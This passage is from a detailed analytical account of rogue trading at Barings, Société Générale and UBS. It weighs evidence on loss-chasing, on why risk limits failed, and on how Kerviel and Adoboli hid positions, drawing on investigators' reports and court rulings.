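| July to October 1994 | −3,700 (t = 1.22) | +4,000 (t = 1.15) |
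| November 1994 to the collapse | +3,200 (t = 1.21) | +4,400 (t = 2.35) |
| The collapse to July 1995 | −100 (t = 0.03) | +2,500 (t = 1.88) |

The 4,400 extra contracts after bad days between November and the collapse are the only result clearly distinguishable from chance. Brown and Steenbeek call this result "strongly suggestive of doubling activity" and attribute the weaker effect after the collapse to other people unwinding Leeson's positions in a falling market.

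The evidence is weaker than that. The estimated response to bad days was almost as large before November, though less precise. Between November and the collapse, volume also rose after good days, by 3,200 contracts, and the two estimates are too imprecise to show that it rose more after bad days. Brown and Steenbeek find a significant difference between the two slopes, but the slopes have opposite signs, so the difference could just mean that people trade more after any large move. Many large moves followed the Kobe earthquake, and average daily volume rose by about 40 per cent in Osaka too.

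Bond futures showed no such effect. Brown and Steenbeek's explanation is that the bond market reflected much more than Leeson's trading. But his account made up 24 per cent of SIMEX's volume in those contracts by November 1994, so if he was doubling in bonds as well, one might expect some sign of it. Figures for a whole market cannot identify a trader, and Brown and Steenbeek say only that "someone, probably Leeson" was doubling.

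The second test is better because it uses Leeson's own positions, which the Singapore inspectors had listed for each day from 25 January to 24 February 1995. His combined bet on shares and against bonds grew as his losses grew, and the relationship was significant at the 1 per cent level. But the data cover only a month, in which the market mostly fell and Leeson mostly bought. A larger position also produces larger losses, so the causation could run partly the other way. Leeson sold only when he was ahead, and then only modestly, which is more persuasive than the correlation because a trader who was simply buying every day would not have done that.

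Leeson raised his bets while he was losing, as he had in 1993, but he did not double them after each loss. His Nikkei position grew only a little more than twofold between 27 January and 22 February.

His defence was that his buying would push the market up, which would have given him better than even odds. Brown and Steenbeek compared prices in Singapore and Osaka every 15 minutes and found that Singapore's were higher by about half an index point from November and by 0.7 points between the earthquake and his departure. These gaps are tiny on an index of around 18,000, and a gap of 0.4 to 0.5 points remained after he left. Arbitrage would have spread any effect of his buying to Osaka, so the test could miss some of it. Even so, his buying did not prevent the fall in the market that ruined him.

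### When a bigger loss costs the trader nothing

At the end of 1994 Leeson was hiding about £200 million of losses. A trader in that position will lose his job and reputation if anyone finds out, and may go to prison. If he bets another £200 million on a coin toss and wins, the loss disappears. If he loses, the bank is down £400 million, but he faces much the same punishment as before. The bet gains the bank nothing on average, but it gives him an even chance of escape at little extra risk to himself. Even with a 10 per cent chance of winning, the same bet would be in his interest, though it would lose the bank £160 million on average.

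Armstrong and Brigo (2017), in *Optimizing S-shaped utility and implications for risk management*, argue that a trader who behaves like this may be rational. Traders who bring down a bank "personally only lose their job and possibly their reputation", so we should judge their choices by their own pay rather than the bank's results.

The argument applies only beyond a certain loss. A trader who has lost £20,000 by mistake can confess and expect a reprimand, so the argument doesn't explain why he hides the first loss. But hiding it probably lowers that threshold, because a false entry can end a career even when the loss behind it is small. Leeson, who hid his trades almost from the start, may have felt it was too late to confess when he had lost only a few million pounds. Further losses can also still matter to a trader beyond the threshold, because a larger loss may bring a longer sentence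 and some traders will care about colleagues who lose their jobs.

A bank's managers can face the same temptation. According to Brown and Steenbeek, the finance scholars Kane and DeTrask suggested that Barings' managers may have known about Leeson's exposures and let him increase them as their only chance of averting disaster. The Singapore inspectors did not accuse the managers of this.

### Why a risk limit may not restrain him

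Banks often set risk limits in terms of value at risk. If a position has a 1 per cent value at risk of £10 million, there is a 1 per cent chance of losing more than that over a given period. Expected shortfall is the average loss in the worst 1 per cent of cases, and the Basel Committee endorsed it in 2012 and 2013. Here are both measures for four doublers, calculated over a whole cycle of bets:

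| Losses before he stops | Worst loss | Chance of it | 1% value at risk | 1% expected shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 1 in 16 | 15 | 15 |
| 7 | 127 | 1 in 128 | no loss | 99 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1 in 1,024 | no loss | 99 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1 in 1,048,576 | no loss | 99 |

The supervised trader in the first row has the highest value at risk of the four, and so appears the most dangerous. The others have less than a 1 per cent chance of a losing cycle, so their value at risk shows no loss. Expected shortfall is a better measure, but it stays at 99 units from the second row down, because the loss grows as fast as its probability shrinks.

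The trader himself may care less about the bottom rows than the top one. Armstrong and Brigo give him an S-shaped utility function, an idea from the psychologists Kahneman and Tversky. Utility measures how much an outcome matters to someone, and in the S-shaped version each further pound lost hurts less than the one before. If, for example, the pain is the square root of the loss, then losing 1,023 units hurts only about eight times as much as losing 15 but is 64 times less likely, so the prospect of the larger loss deters him less.

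Armstrong and Brigo proved that such a trader may be able to reach the same expected utility with an expected-shortfall limit as without one. A value-at-risk limit is even weaker. Their proof uses a bet much like the doubler's, with a moderate gain almost all the time and a tiny probability of an enormous loss. They make the loss larger as they make it less likely, which keeps expected shortfall exactly at the limit.

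This result depends on strong assumptions. On a fair coin, the limit would still have some effect, because a doubler with a limit of 99 units could play for 1 unit per cycle but not for 2. A trader can escape the limit completely only in a market that overpays people for insuring others against extreme events. The proof assumes that the price of this insurance relative to the odds has no upper bound, as is typical in the Black–Scholes model, the standard textbook model of option prices. The trader must also be able to obtain any pattern of gains and losses, in any quantity, without moving the price, and the bank must measure his risk only once, by the final outcome.

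Armstrong and Brigo got mixed results when they relaxed these assumptions in *The ineffectiveness of coherent risk measures* (2019). If the trader can buy only assets with normally distributed returns, where extreme events are very rare, a 1 per cent expected-shortfall limit works under realistic conditions. They then used real prices, including the gap between buying and selling prices, for options on the S&P 500 index on five days in February 2014. Under both of their probability models, a trader who cared nothing about the size of his losses could have defeated a 1 per cent limit on all five days. But they still assumed he could trade unlimited quantities, and they chose one of the models for its fit to market prices rather than its realism.

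*Risk, utility and sensitivity to large losses* (2024) gives a related condition: expected shortfall responds properly to large losses only if every position that costs nothing to set up has a positive expected shortfall. A bank therefore cannot tell whether a limit on expected shortfall will work without also knowing what the trader can buy.

Armstrong and Brigo propose giving each further pound of loss more weight than the last. If the risk manager squares the losses before averaging them, the four doublers in the table score roughly 14, 126, 1,022 and more than a million. A limit on such a score does restrain the trader in the markets Armstrong and Brigo consider reasonable.

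The other remedy is to measure risk more often. The doubler has to bet 512 units on the tenth toss, which anyone who checks each bet will notice. Armstrong, Brigo and Tse (2020), in *The importance of dynamic risk constraints for limited liability operators*, found that a limit applied throughout the trading period can restrain a trader who deals only in the underlying asset, because it effectively caps his position. For this to work, the bank has to calculate his risk over a short enough period and account for sufficiently extreme losses. In their numerical examples, he took the largest position the limit allowed whenever he was well into a loss. They argue that the limit may fail again if he can also trade options, because he can keep renewing bets that each comply with it.

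All these models assume that the bank knows what the trader holds. *Curbing rogue behaviour*, an article for practitioners, uses "rogue trader" to mean someone who maximises his own expected utility, whether or not he hides anything. A daily cap would have stopped Leeson if somebody in London had applied it to account 88888. Kerviel's desk had a cap, but his fictitious trades made him appear to be under it.

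## Société Générale, 2005 to 2008: a trader who also hid his gains

Jérôme Kerviel joined Société Générale in August 2000. He started in the middle office, whose staff check that traders' deals enter the bank's systems correctly, and then became a trading assistant. In January 2005 he joined the Delta One Listed Products trading team. By January 2008 he was hiding a position of €49 billion.

The main account of the case is the report that Société Générale's internal investigators, the General Inspection department, completed on 20 May 2008. They investigated their own employer and could not question the manager who had supervised Kerviel until January 2007, because he had left the bank. Their figures are more reliable than this suggests, because they matched Kerviel's futures against outside records and the French courts later accepted the total loss. However, they could not reconcile his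 positions in shares, which were much smaller.

### From €10 million to €49 billion

In July 2005 Kerviel took a position of about €10 million in shares of the insurer Allianz, betting first on a rise and then on a fall. He entered his first fictitious trades at about the same time.

The table shows how his hidden positions grew. The results for 2005 and 2006 are the inspectors' early estimates, from Société Générale's *Progress report of the Special Committee of the Board of Directors* (2008). The inspectors also charted his real results for 2007. The Tribunal de grande instance de Paris (2010), which tried Kerviel, recorded the main figures as the bank had given them to investigators.

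| Date | Hidden position | Hidden result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2005 | About €10 million in one share | Gain of €180,000 for 2005 |
| August 2006 | About €140 million, mostly in shares | Gain of €1.8 million for 2006 |
| End of March 2007 | €5.6 billion, betting on a fall in share indices | Close to zero for the year so far |
| July 2007 | Over €30 billion, betting on a fall | Loss of €2.2 billion |
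| End of August 2007 | Close to zero | Gain of €500 million |
| 31 October 2007 | €30 billion, betting on a fall | Not given |
| 31 December 2007 | Close to zero | Gain of about €1.5 billion |
| 18 January 2008 | €49 billion, betting on a rise | Loss of about €2.7 billion since 1 January |

The last position was nearly 400 times the limit for Kerviel's whole desk.

Kerviel began by hiding gains. All the false results that the inspectors' interim report lists for 2005 and 2006 are losses, and a trader enters a false loss to hide a real gain. The inspectors' findings do not support The Wall Street Journal's report, published soon after the bank announced the loss, that "myriad small losses compounded into a huge financial hole".

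In early 2007 his real results started to swing. These are the figures for his main portfolio:

| | January 2007 | February 2007 | March 2007 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declared result | +€0.6 million | +€1.0 million | +€1.4 million |
| Real result | −€15.7 million | +€45.0 million | −€27.8 million |

His managers saw only the first row, which looks like the record of a careful trader who was slowly improving.

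From mid-March, Kerviel sold an average of 1,700 futures a day on the DAX, Germany's main share index. The market went against him, and by July he was hiding a loss of €2.156 billion. Reuters (2008) reported that a computer expert working for Kerviel's lawyer said Kerviel had told him of a €2.2 billion loss in June. The court's judgment dates the loss to 31 July, but according to the inspectors' interim report he was closing the position from 24 July, so the loss probably peaked earlier.

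In these months Kerviel, like Leeson in his last weeks, was adding to a losing bet, and exposure would have ended his career. Then the American mortgage crisis pushed share prices down, and by the end of August he had closed the position at a profit. He had escaped his losses, as Leeson probably had in the summer of 1993, and like Leeson he started again. In September he made a second bet that share prices would fall, which he closed by the end of the year. This left him with almost no position and a hidden profit of €1.471 billion according to the court's judgment, or €1.487 billion according to the inspectors.

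### Why hide a profit?

Kerviel could not declare the profit without revealing how he had made it. He told police it was "impossible to generate such profits with small positions". When his superiors questioned him on 18 January 2008, he said he had wanted to keep the money in reserve and declare it in later years to meet his targets.

He had already started to use some of the hidden profit. In December 2007 he moved €1.51 billion out of the portfolio that held his futures profits, but entered false losses of only €1.47 billion. The difference of €39.3 million stayed in his official results, where it more than covered a €36 million loss on shares. He declared a profit of €43 million for 2007, six times his figure for 2006. He attributed €25 million of this to arbitrage in other banks' turbo warrants, but the inspectors recalculated those trades one by one and found only about €3 million.

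His bonus for 2006 had been €60,000. He asked for €600,000 for 2007, and the bank agreed to €300,000.

Chasing losses can therefore explain part of 2007, but not how the final position began. On 1 January 2008 Kerviel had no losses to recover and no position to defend. Over the next 13 working days he bought €49 billion of futures because, as he told the police, he expected the market to recover within three months. The hidden profit, which he called his "mattress", probably made him bolder, since he could lose €1.5 billion before he was behind overall. He may have started something like doubling at the end, when he traded another €11 billion on 17 and 18 January with the bet already losing.

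Hiding the profit also took as much work as hiding a loss would have. Kerviel had no open position on 31 December, but he still had to maintain a false loss of nearly €1.5 billion in the bank's records, and that entry eventually led to his discovery.

### Three kinds of false entry

The inspectors found more than a thousand false entries.

| False entry | Number | What it hid | Why the checks missed it |
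|---|---|---|---|
| A fictitious trade that offset a real position | 947 | The risk of open positions, and gains or losses on them | Kerviel cancelled it before confirmation or settlement |
| A fictitious purchase and sale of the same quantity at different prices | 115 | Gains or losses on positions he had closed | He usually cancelled both trades in time, and nobody compared the prices with the market |
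| A temporary provision, which adjusts a trader's calculated result | At least 9 | Gains or losses during a month | Staff checked provisions only at the end of the month |

Kerviel needed offsetting trades that would count in the risk figures but take a long time to reach anyone who might check them. The trading system accepted placeholders such as "pending" when a trader had not yet settled the details of a deal. It counted these trades when calculating risk but did not pass them to the accounts. The counterparty was a placeholder or a blank in 743 of the 947 trades, although the inspectors accept that a few of the blanks may have been honest mistakes.

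In most of the others, he named Clickoptions, a subsidiary of the bank. Société Générale did not confirm trades with its subsidiary and compared the two sets of records only once a month. He also chose settlement dates far in the future, because banks normally confirmed such trades only a few days before they were due. When a check approached, he cancelled the trade and entered another.

The paired trades created a false result without creating a position. On 1 March 2007, for example, he recorded a purchase of 2,266,500 Solarworld shares at €63 and a sale of the same number at €53. This gave him a false loss of €22.7 million to offset a real gain.

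Provisions were meant to correct errors in the bank's valuation models. Only trading assistants were supposed to enter them, but the software let traders do it too. A normal provision was worth tens or hundreds of thousands of euros, while Kerviel's largest was worth almost €1.5 billion. The bank did not carry out its monthly check at the end of January or July, according to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris. That makes it seem less careless that one of his provisions stood from 31 July to 1 August 2007, across the end of a month.

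Kerviel's assistant entered almost 15 per cent of the fictitious trades and most of the large provisions. The assistant worked for the operations division and was supposed to be one of the first checks on Kerviel. On 31 December 2007 he sent Kerviel an e-mail with the subject "Valo JK + EUR 1,464,129,513", a figure very close to the hidden profit. The inspectors treated this as a sign of possible collusion, but the criminal investigation prevented them from questioning the assistant, so they left the matter to the courts, where only Kerviel stood trial.

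### Forged e-mails and Finnish warrants

Sometimes cancelling a trade was not enough, because someone asked for a document. In spring 2007, staff comparing the front office's results with the accounts found an €88 million discrepancy in certain futures. Kerviel said the entries corrected the value of some expired warrants, and produced a description of the warrants in Finnish. It contained figures that matched his story, and nobody had time to check the rest.

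The next month's break was €142.8 million. Kerviel again blamed warrants and invented two to explain it. But his invented corrections came to €156.8 million, so he invented two more deals to bring the total down by €13.9 million. He then forwarded forged e-mails to support his explanation.

Five of the seven forged e-mails were dated between April and June 2007, and the other two were dated January 2008. Most carried the names of people at other banks. The inspectors searched the bank's e-mail archive and found that Kerviel had never received any of them. The staff who accepted the e-mails could presumably have asked for the same search.

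### What his managers tolerated

From November 2004, Kerviel and his manager exchanged e-mails about directional bets that Kerviel opened and closed within the day. The manager tolerated these bets, although they had nothing to do with Kerviel's job and were unusual for such a junior trader. In July 2005 the manager discovered that Kerviel had held about €10 million of Allianz shares overnight without a hedge. He reprimanded Kerviel but made no formal record, and he missed the fictitious trades that Kerviel was using to hide the position.

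That was probably the best chance to stop Kerviel at little cost to the bank. By then, though, his gambling was normal on the desk. A colleague told investigators, "Everyone knew that Jérôme played and won." Another had seen him trade futures during the day but assumed that he closed all his positions by the evening.

The manager resigned in January 2007, and nobody supervised Kerviel directly from 12 January to 1 April. The desk's most senior trader signed off most of the monthly results without really checking them, and in March Kerviel signed off the results of his own main portfolios. The bank had also raised the desk's risk limit from €75 million to €125 million on 12 January. Kerviel's hidden position in DAX futures grew from about €850 million on 24 January to €5.6 billion at the end of March.

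The inspectors drew attention to this timing, and the lack of a manager must have helped Kerviel. But he had already hidden more than €100 million from his old manager, and his position grew more than fivefold in the first few months under the new one.

The new manager had never run a trading desk and knew little about trading. Each day he checked the desk's net position, which the fictitious trades had made meaningless. The bank also gave him a list of every trade and a program that showed where each day's profit came from. He did not consult either regularly, and the inspectors believe regular checks would have exposed Kerviel. The manager's superior knew he was inexperienced but gave him little help.

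There were other warnings. In a letter to the bank in November 2007, the German derivatives exchange Eurex mentioned a purchase of 6,000 DAX futures in two hours, worth nearly €1.2 billion. A compliance officer passed on Kerviel's explanation, which contradicted Eurex, and the manager accepted it. On four occasions the head of Delta One formally raised Kerviel's reluctance to take holidays. Kerviel talked about his father's death, and took only four days off in 2007.

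The demand for cash had been the clearest warning at Barings, but at Société Générale a single daily payment covered the margin calls for the whole investment bank, so Kerviel's share was hard to see. From April 2007 his main group of portfolios accounted for about a quarter of the deposits that the bank's equity derivatives division owed its clearing firm in Frankfurt, rising to as much as 60 per cent in early November. The clearing firm's daily statement listed his account separately, but the staff who received it did not know whose account it was. A monthly spreadsheet showing the cost of the deposits went only to a manager five levels above him.

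### Seventy-four alerts

The inspectors counted an alert whenever control staff exchanged e-mails about an anomaly in Kerviel's trades. Of the 74 alerts they found, 39 were directly linked to the fraud, 25 were indirectly linked, and 10 had no link that they could establish. Other writers can reach different totals because they count different categories, or because the final report dropped an alert that the interim report had included. The 39 directly linked alerts are the most useful count, since the inspectors thought that following up any of them could have uncovered the fraud.

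The earliest direct alert dates from June 2006. In May 2007 staff noticed a trade due to mature on a Saturday. In July they found a €7 billion trade with a placeholder as its counterparty. Kerviel himself caused an alert in December, when he asked why his brokerage fees were so high.

The inspectors concluded that staff had followed their procedures in nearly every case. When an employee responsible for clearing breaks asked Kerviel about one, he would cancel or change the trade. The break disappeared, so the employee's work was done. The procedures did not require anyone to verify his explanation or to tell a superior that the sum was very large. Kerviel also varied his methods so that he rarely had to deal with the same person twice.

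This explanation suits the bank's employees but makes the bank itself look worse. The bank had no check on cancelled trades, the one place where Kerviel's false entries would have stood out together. It also had no check on trades with placeholders or distant settlement dates.

### Eleven days of questions

At the end of December 2007 Kerviel was hiding his profit behind eight fictitious forwards with Clickoptions. Forwards are like futures but are agreed privately instead of on an exchange. The bank was about to compare its records with those of Clickoptions for the annual accounts, so at the start of January he replaced it as counterparty with Baader, a small German broker. This avoided the comparison, but Société Générale had no agreement with Baader to exchange collateral, so its systems treated the full exposure as money the bank could lose if Baader failed.

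On Monday 7 January the risk department's daily report showed an exposure to Baader so large that staff suspected a mistake. The next day an employee in a front-office support team asked Kerviel about it. He replied that it "materializes the give up of puts made late" and that he owed the counterparty money. The employee later admitted not understanding this. On Wednesday a colleague twice asked Kerviel to correct the problem, and he cancelled the eight trades. The next morning his assistant entered the provision of nearly €1.5 billion to keep the profit hidden. The exposure disappeared from the report, and the risk department considered the matter closed.

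**15 and 16 January.** Kerviel had cancelled the trades too late. On 8 January the back office had sent a copy of its records, which he could not change, to the accountants who calculate how much capital the bank must hold against its risks. Their results on 15 January showed that the eight trades had added about €3 billion to the figure. The accountants asked the support team, which said that the trades no longer existed and forwarded Kerviel's e-mails. They also asked Kerviel, who falsely claimed that another accounting team had approved the entries.

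The next day the operations, accounting and finance departments passed the question around. One accountant asked colleagues to investigate, and they replied that everything was fine from their point of view. The middle office had received terms for the trades that were forged by Kerviel, and it reported that the paperwork was in order. A specialist telephoned him several times but could not follow his answers. That evening an accountant decided they needed a meeting.

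**17 and 18 January.** By now Kerviel had learned that the problem was the missing collateral agreement. He told the meeting that the real counterparty was Deutsche Bank, with which Société Générale had such an agreement. This reduced the figure to about €390 million, but the accountants still wanted a signed contract. On the same day he traded another €8.15 billion of futures.

On Friday 18 January the accountants took the problem to the trading division. An employee there was surprised that the trades were so large and that the counterparty was a broker. He couldn't make sense of the file, so he went to Kerviel's desk and questioned him repeatedly. Kerviel sent him another forged e-mail. At a meeting that evening, one of the managers suggested calling the person at Deutsche Bank who had supposedly made the trades. The call showed that the bank had not made them.

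On Saturday 19 January, the bank called Kerviel back from Normandy and questioned him until the middle of the night. He admitted only to hiding a profit of €1.4 billion. Meanwhile, other staff searched the systems, and on Sunday they found that he also held €49 billion of futures.

The inspectors' timeline mentions 28 employees by number. Most of them asked a reasonable question or passed one on, and several admitted that they hadn't understood the answer. But the risk department and the middle office both treated the matter as settled because Kerviel had cancelled the trades or supplied a document. For eleven days, his colleagues e-mailed one another, but nobody asked the supposed counterparty to confirm the trades. Kerviel had spent two and a half years avoiding this ordinary check, and he was still building his position during those eleven days.

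### How the loss reached €6.4 billion

The bank began selling on Monday 21 January. Markets had started to fall on the Friday, and that Monday share prices dropped by 3.9 per cent in Tokyo and 5.5 per cent in Hong Kong. According to the Tribunal de grande instance de Paris, the position had lost €2.7 billion before the sale and lost another €3.6 billion during it. (The judgment also gives the loss on 18 January as €1.2 billion. The difference is almost exactly the hidden profit from 2007, so the smaller figure is probably the net one.)

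More than half of the loss therefore came after the bank had found the position. Waiting to sell might have turned out better or worse, but the bank could hardly have justified it. The position was larger than the bank's €31.3 billion of capital, so another fall of the same size might have threatened its survival. The loss depended on bad timing, but the size of the hidden position left the bank no choice about when to sell.

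The inspectors then looked for other traders who had used Kerviel's techniques. They examined 315 employees whose trades or behaviour matched some of the warning signs and found no similar fraud. This is some evidence that he was exceptional, although a search based on his methods would probably have missed a trader who used different ones.

### Did his superiors know?

Kerviel admitted at once that he had entered fictitious trades, but argued that his superiors must have realised what he was doing. He told the police he could not believe they were unaware of the sums involved, and said their passivity had encouraged him to continue. He listed more than a dozen warnings, including the breaks, the letters from Eurex and his lack of holidays.

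But he also told the police that if his positions had appeared without their false hedges, his superiors would have made him reduce them. If he believed that, he can't have thought they already knew how large the positions were. The inspectors concluded that neither his superiors nor his colleagues knew the size of his positions or how he hid them. His superiors did know that he gambled during the day and that the desk often broke its limit, sometimes by as much as half. But the breaches they tolerated were in the millions or tens of millions of euros, far smaller than the €30 billion in positions he was hiding.

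The criminal courts sided with the bank on this point. In October 2010 the Paris court convicted Kerviel of breach of trust, forgery and fraudulently entering data in a computer system. It sentenced him to five years in prison, two of them suspended, and ordered him to repay the whole €4.9 billion. He had presented himself as a victim of a culture of greed, but the judges called him a "cynic", according to The Independent's *€4.9bn fine for man who (almost) broke the bank*. The Cour d'appel de Paris (2012) upheld the judgment.

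In March 2014 the Cour de cassation (2014), France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, confirmed the conviction but overturned the damages. Until then, French criminal courts had not let a victim's carelessness reduce the damages for a deliberate offence. The court abandoned that rule, and the legal commentary *Faute contre fraude* (2016) counts the change among the most remarkable in French criminal case law in decades.

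The appeal court in Versailles then had to consider the bank's own faults. In September 2016 it set the loss at €4,915,610,154 and ordered Kerviel to pay €1 million, about one five-thousandth of it. In passages of the ruling that Kerviel's lawyers later quoted, the judges attribute the bank's failings to "managerial choices" rather than isolated negligence, and find that these failings played a "major and decisive role" in causing the loss. Reuters' *SocGen reels from record 7 billion U.S. dollar rogue trader fraud* quotes the bank's chairman, Daniel Bouton, insisting in January 2008 that "it is not a risk management fault".

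Kerviel had more success, for a time, in the labour courts. A French employer has two months to begin disciplinary action after learning of misconduct. In June 2016 a labour tribunal decided that the bank had missed this deadline and awarded him about €450,000, including his bonus for 2007. The bank replied in its *Kerviel case* that the breaches it could see were tiny compared with the positions he had hidden. The Paris appeal court reversed the award in December 2018. It still found no proof that Kerviel had meant to harm the bank, and thought that he had acted for money and his career.

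The Cour de cassation (2021) upheld that decision on 17 March 2021, apparently the last ruling in the case. It reasoned that the criminal conviction rested on the finding that Kerviel had hidden his trading from the bank, so the labour courts had to accept this finding. The court therefore did not investigate afresh what his superiors knew, and the evidence on that question still comes mainly from the inspectors and the criminal courts. That evidence suggests that his managers knew he was speculating but never found out how large his bets were.

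## UBS, 2008 to 2011: a fraud in a bank that had checked for one

In July 2008, six months after Société Générale discovered Kerviel's trades, UBS's operational risk department reviewed in detail whether one of the bank's own traders could do the same. According to the FSA's later summary, the department concluded that no bank could rule out unauthorised trading entirely, but it found no weakness that a trader could exploit systematically for a long time. The lesser problems it found were that reports of cancelled and amended trades did not pick out unusual patterns, supervisors lacked useful information about their traders, and control staff did not challenge traders enough. The department also suggested a separate review of the exchange-traded-fund (ETF) desk because its business was complex. UBS gave the findings to the FSA, which was satisfied with the bank's plans.

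Kweku Adoboli worked on that desk, and according to prosecutors he hid his first loss three months later.

In December 2010 the department looked again and reported that UBS had dealt with the problems. Supervisors now had a computer system, the Supervisory Control Portal, which sent them reports and alerts about trades. Communication and training had supposedly made control staff readier to challenge traders. The department decided the ETF desk did not need its own review after all, because internal auditors had recently covered it.

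The FSA does not identify this audit. If it was the June 2010 audit, the auditors had found that supervisors did not always receive the reports they needed, and that compliance staff were not monitoring how supervisors used the new system. They graded these findings medium risk. Findings of that grade did not go to the board's committees, and the auditors could close them on documentary evidence without testing whether anything had changed. The auditors closed all the findings. A year later, reports about Adoboli's trades were going to the wrong supervisor.

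By December 2010 Adoboli had been hiding trades for two years. That month John Hughes, who traded beside him, reported him to a senior trader for exceeding his limits. Hughes testified that Adoboli got a telling-off and that relations between the two men soured, according to Estelle Shirbon's Reuters report *UBS trader knew of Adoboli's secret account, said nothing*. UBS dropped the idea of examining the desk in the same month as Hughes's complaint.

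### A small loss and two quiet years

Adoboli joined UBS as a graduate trainee in 2003 and moved in 2006 to the ETF desk, where he and Hughes were at first the only traders. Shirbon reported that he told the court they had been "kids" in charge of a $50 billion book.

According to the prosecution's account in The Independent's *'Bonus greed drove trader to lose £1.4bn'*, he began in October 2008, when he lost $400,000 on a single trade and covered the loss by inventing a profitable trade to match it. The independent investigators whom UBS appointed at the regulators' request found unauthorised trading and concealment from December 2008 onwards. Their finding supports the prosecution's outline, but not its account of that trade.

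This beginning is closer to the usual story of a rogue trader than the other two, because Leeson's hidden positions were large from the start and Kerviel first hid gains. But what followed does not fit that story, because the investigators found that Adoboli hid trades consistently for about two and a half years while the amounts stayed far below those of 2011. If he had been doubling his bets to recover that first $400,000, he would have been ruined or exposed much sooner.

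Meanwhile, UBS raised his pay from £33,000 and a bonus of £7,500 in 2005 to £110,000 and a bonus of £250,000 for 2010. It also accepted him onto a junior management programme. FINMA (2012), the Swiss financial regulator, criticised the bank for sending "misleading signals" by giving pay rises and bonuses to a trader who had clearly and repeatedly broken compliance rules.

### The umbrella

At least some of what Adoboli hid in these years was profit. He declared part of what he made and held back the rest to use on days when the desk lost money. According to a trial report on MyJoyOnline, Hughes told him in January 2011 he lived in "blue sky scenarios". Adoboli replied that it often rained: "I learned that last year. So I built an umbrella."

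These invented figures show how such a reserve works:

| Month | Real result | Declared result | Left in the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +$10 million | +$2 million | $8 million |
| 2 | −$4 million | +$2 million | $2 million |
| 3 | +$8 million | +$2 million | $8 million |
| 4 | −$6 million | +$2 million | $0 |

The declared total for the four months is correct, because the desk did make $8 million. But the bank sees no losing months, so it cannot tell that the traders took enough risk to lose $6 million in a single month.

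The best evidence on how Adoboli used the umbrella comes from the FSA's successor, the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which banned Hughes from regulated finance in 2014. The FCA had Hughes's admissions and his electronic chats with Adoboli. Hughes said he felt "a bit sick" when he learned of the umbrella on 20 January 2011. By 7 February he was telling Adoboli to leave it out of the desk's results for the year, and later that month he began suggesting how to divide a day's profit between the umbrella and the official figures. On 14 March Adoboli considered releasing some of the umbrella money, and Hughes advised against it because the day's trading had not been "that bad". On 14 April Hughes asked for some to cover a loss of his own, and Adoboli told him he would get it.

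Hughes had reported Adoboli only a few weeks before he learned of the umbrella. He testified that he felt as if he had "stitched him up", and that this was one reason he did not report him again. By April Hughes had a stronger reason, because he was asking for the hidden money himself. He usually reported the desk's daily results, and he told the FCA that by leaving out the umbrella he was "lying every day". He also admitted that he kept quiet partly because he was complicit.

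The FCA gives no figure for the umbrella's size, so the evidence comes from the press. Business Today puts the surplus at $40 million by the end of 2010. The Local reports that Adoboli's former supervisor, Ronald Greenidge, was asked in court about a "$40 million umbrella fund" and denied having known of it. Prosecutors spoke of tens of millions of pounds by May 2011. These figures are close enough to suggest the right order of magnitude. If $40 million is correct, Adoboli was holding back more than four times the revenue the whole desk declared for 2010.

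The two sides at the trial disagreed about where the umbrella came from. Prosecutors traced it to a spreadsheet that Adoboli e-mailed to himself on Boxing Day 2009. *Adoboli trial focuses on 'genesis of umbrella'* (Financial News from Europe, 2012) reports that his barrister suggested it grew out of a spreadsheet that another trader, Darren Bailey, had sent him in April 2011. Bailey called this "ridiculous". Adoboli had told Hughes about the umbrella in January, which weakens the defence's account. Still, Bailey may have known about the idea. In March 2011 Adoboli had sent him a message about "holding some back for a rainy day", and Bailey was said to have asked in a group chat whether he had used the "slush". Bailey said he did not know what he had meant.

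Adoboli told the court that the umbrella offset the desk's rising costs and gave its traders a "cash buffer" so that they could trade with more confidence. This would have looked responsible to him, since he was not taking the money and the umbrella seemed useful every time it covered a bad day. His colleagues also benefited, because it could cover their mistakes. The managers saw profits without the swings that would have shown how much risk the desk was taking, and they raised its limits in the spring of 2011.

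A reserve like this protects a bank only while the positions stay small. The desk could hold $50 million overnight, and $40 million would have covered an 80 per cent market move against a position of that size. By the end of June 2011 Adoboli's position was so large that a move of less than 3 per cent would have used up the reserve, and at its peak in August a move of a third of 1 per cent would have done so.

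### How he hid the positions

Suppose Adoboli bought $500 million of index futures on an exchange. The trade would be real and would put the desk at ten times its overnight limit. He had three main ways to keep such a trade out of the risk figures.

He could enter a fictitious sale of the same futures to another part of UBS. He could list the other side as "internal" in the front office's risk system, which did not require the name of the desk or a matching purchase in anyone else's records. The FSA and FINMA call these trades one-sided internal futures.

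He could also delay entering the real purchase in the front office's risk system, although it had gone into the system that settled futures. Until he entered it, the risk system showed neither the position nor its profit or loss, so he could choose when a result appeared. Any comparison of the two systems would show the mismatch.

Adoboli's remaining method was to invent an ETF trade with an outside counterparty and give it a distant settlement date, so that no missing payment would expose it before then. He could also use these trades to record false results by entering a price far from the market's or amending the price afterwards, because the systems had no automatic filter for strange prices or enormous amounts. When he changed a price in the risk system, it stayed the same in the system where traders first recorded their deals, so the bank's records did not match.

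Kerviel had also relied on vague counterparties and distant settlement dates. His case prompted UBS's 2008 review, and if these gaps already existed then, a reviewer who tried to copy his methods would probably have found them. Ruwan Weerasekera, who led UBS's internal inquiry, told the court that Adoboli had booked tens of thousands of fake transactions.

### From $31 million to $11.8 billion

Weerasekera showed the jury how far the real positions differed from the reported ones. The June and September figures come from another report by Shirbon, and the August figures come from Keith's sentencing remarks and City A.M.'s *Court hears UBS trader hid risk exposure of $12bn*.

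| Date in 2011 | Real exposure | Exposure reported in the bank's systems |
|---|---|---|
| 23 June | $31 million | Not given |
| 30 June | $1.49 billion | $41.9 million |
| 8 August | $11.8 billion | $2.3 million |
| 14 September | $8.75 billion | Not given |

On 23 June Adoboli's exposure was within the limits. A week later it was almost fifty times as large, and by 8 August it was 236 times what the desk was allowed to hold overnight.

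He spent the last week of June betting on a fall in share prices. Then Greece adopted measures to reduce its deficit, the markets rose, and he lost money. On 1 July he switched to betting on a rise. In his e-mail confessing to the fraud, he wrote that he had done this "to try and make the money back", and that he had had a couple of chances to get out for a negligible loss but had not moved quickly enough. In July and August fears about the euro and the American government's credit rating pushed the markets down.

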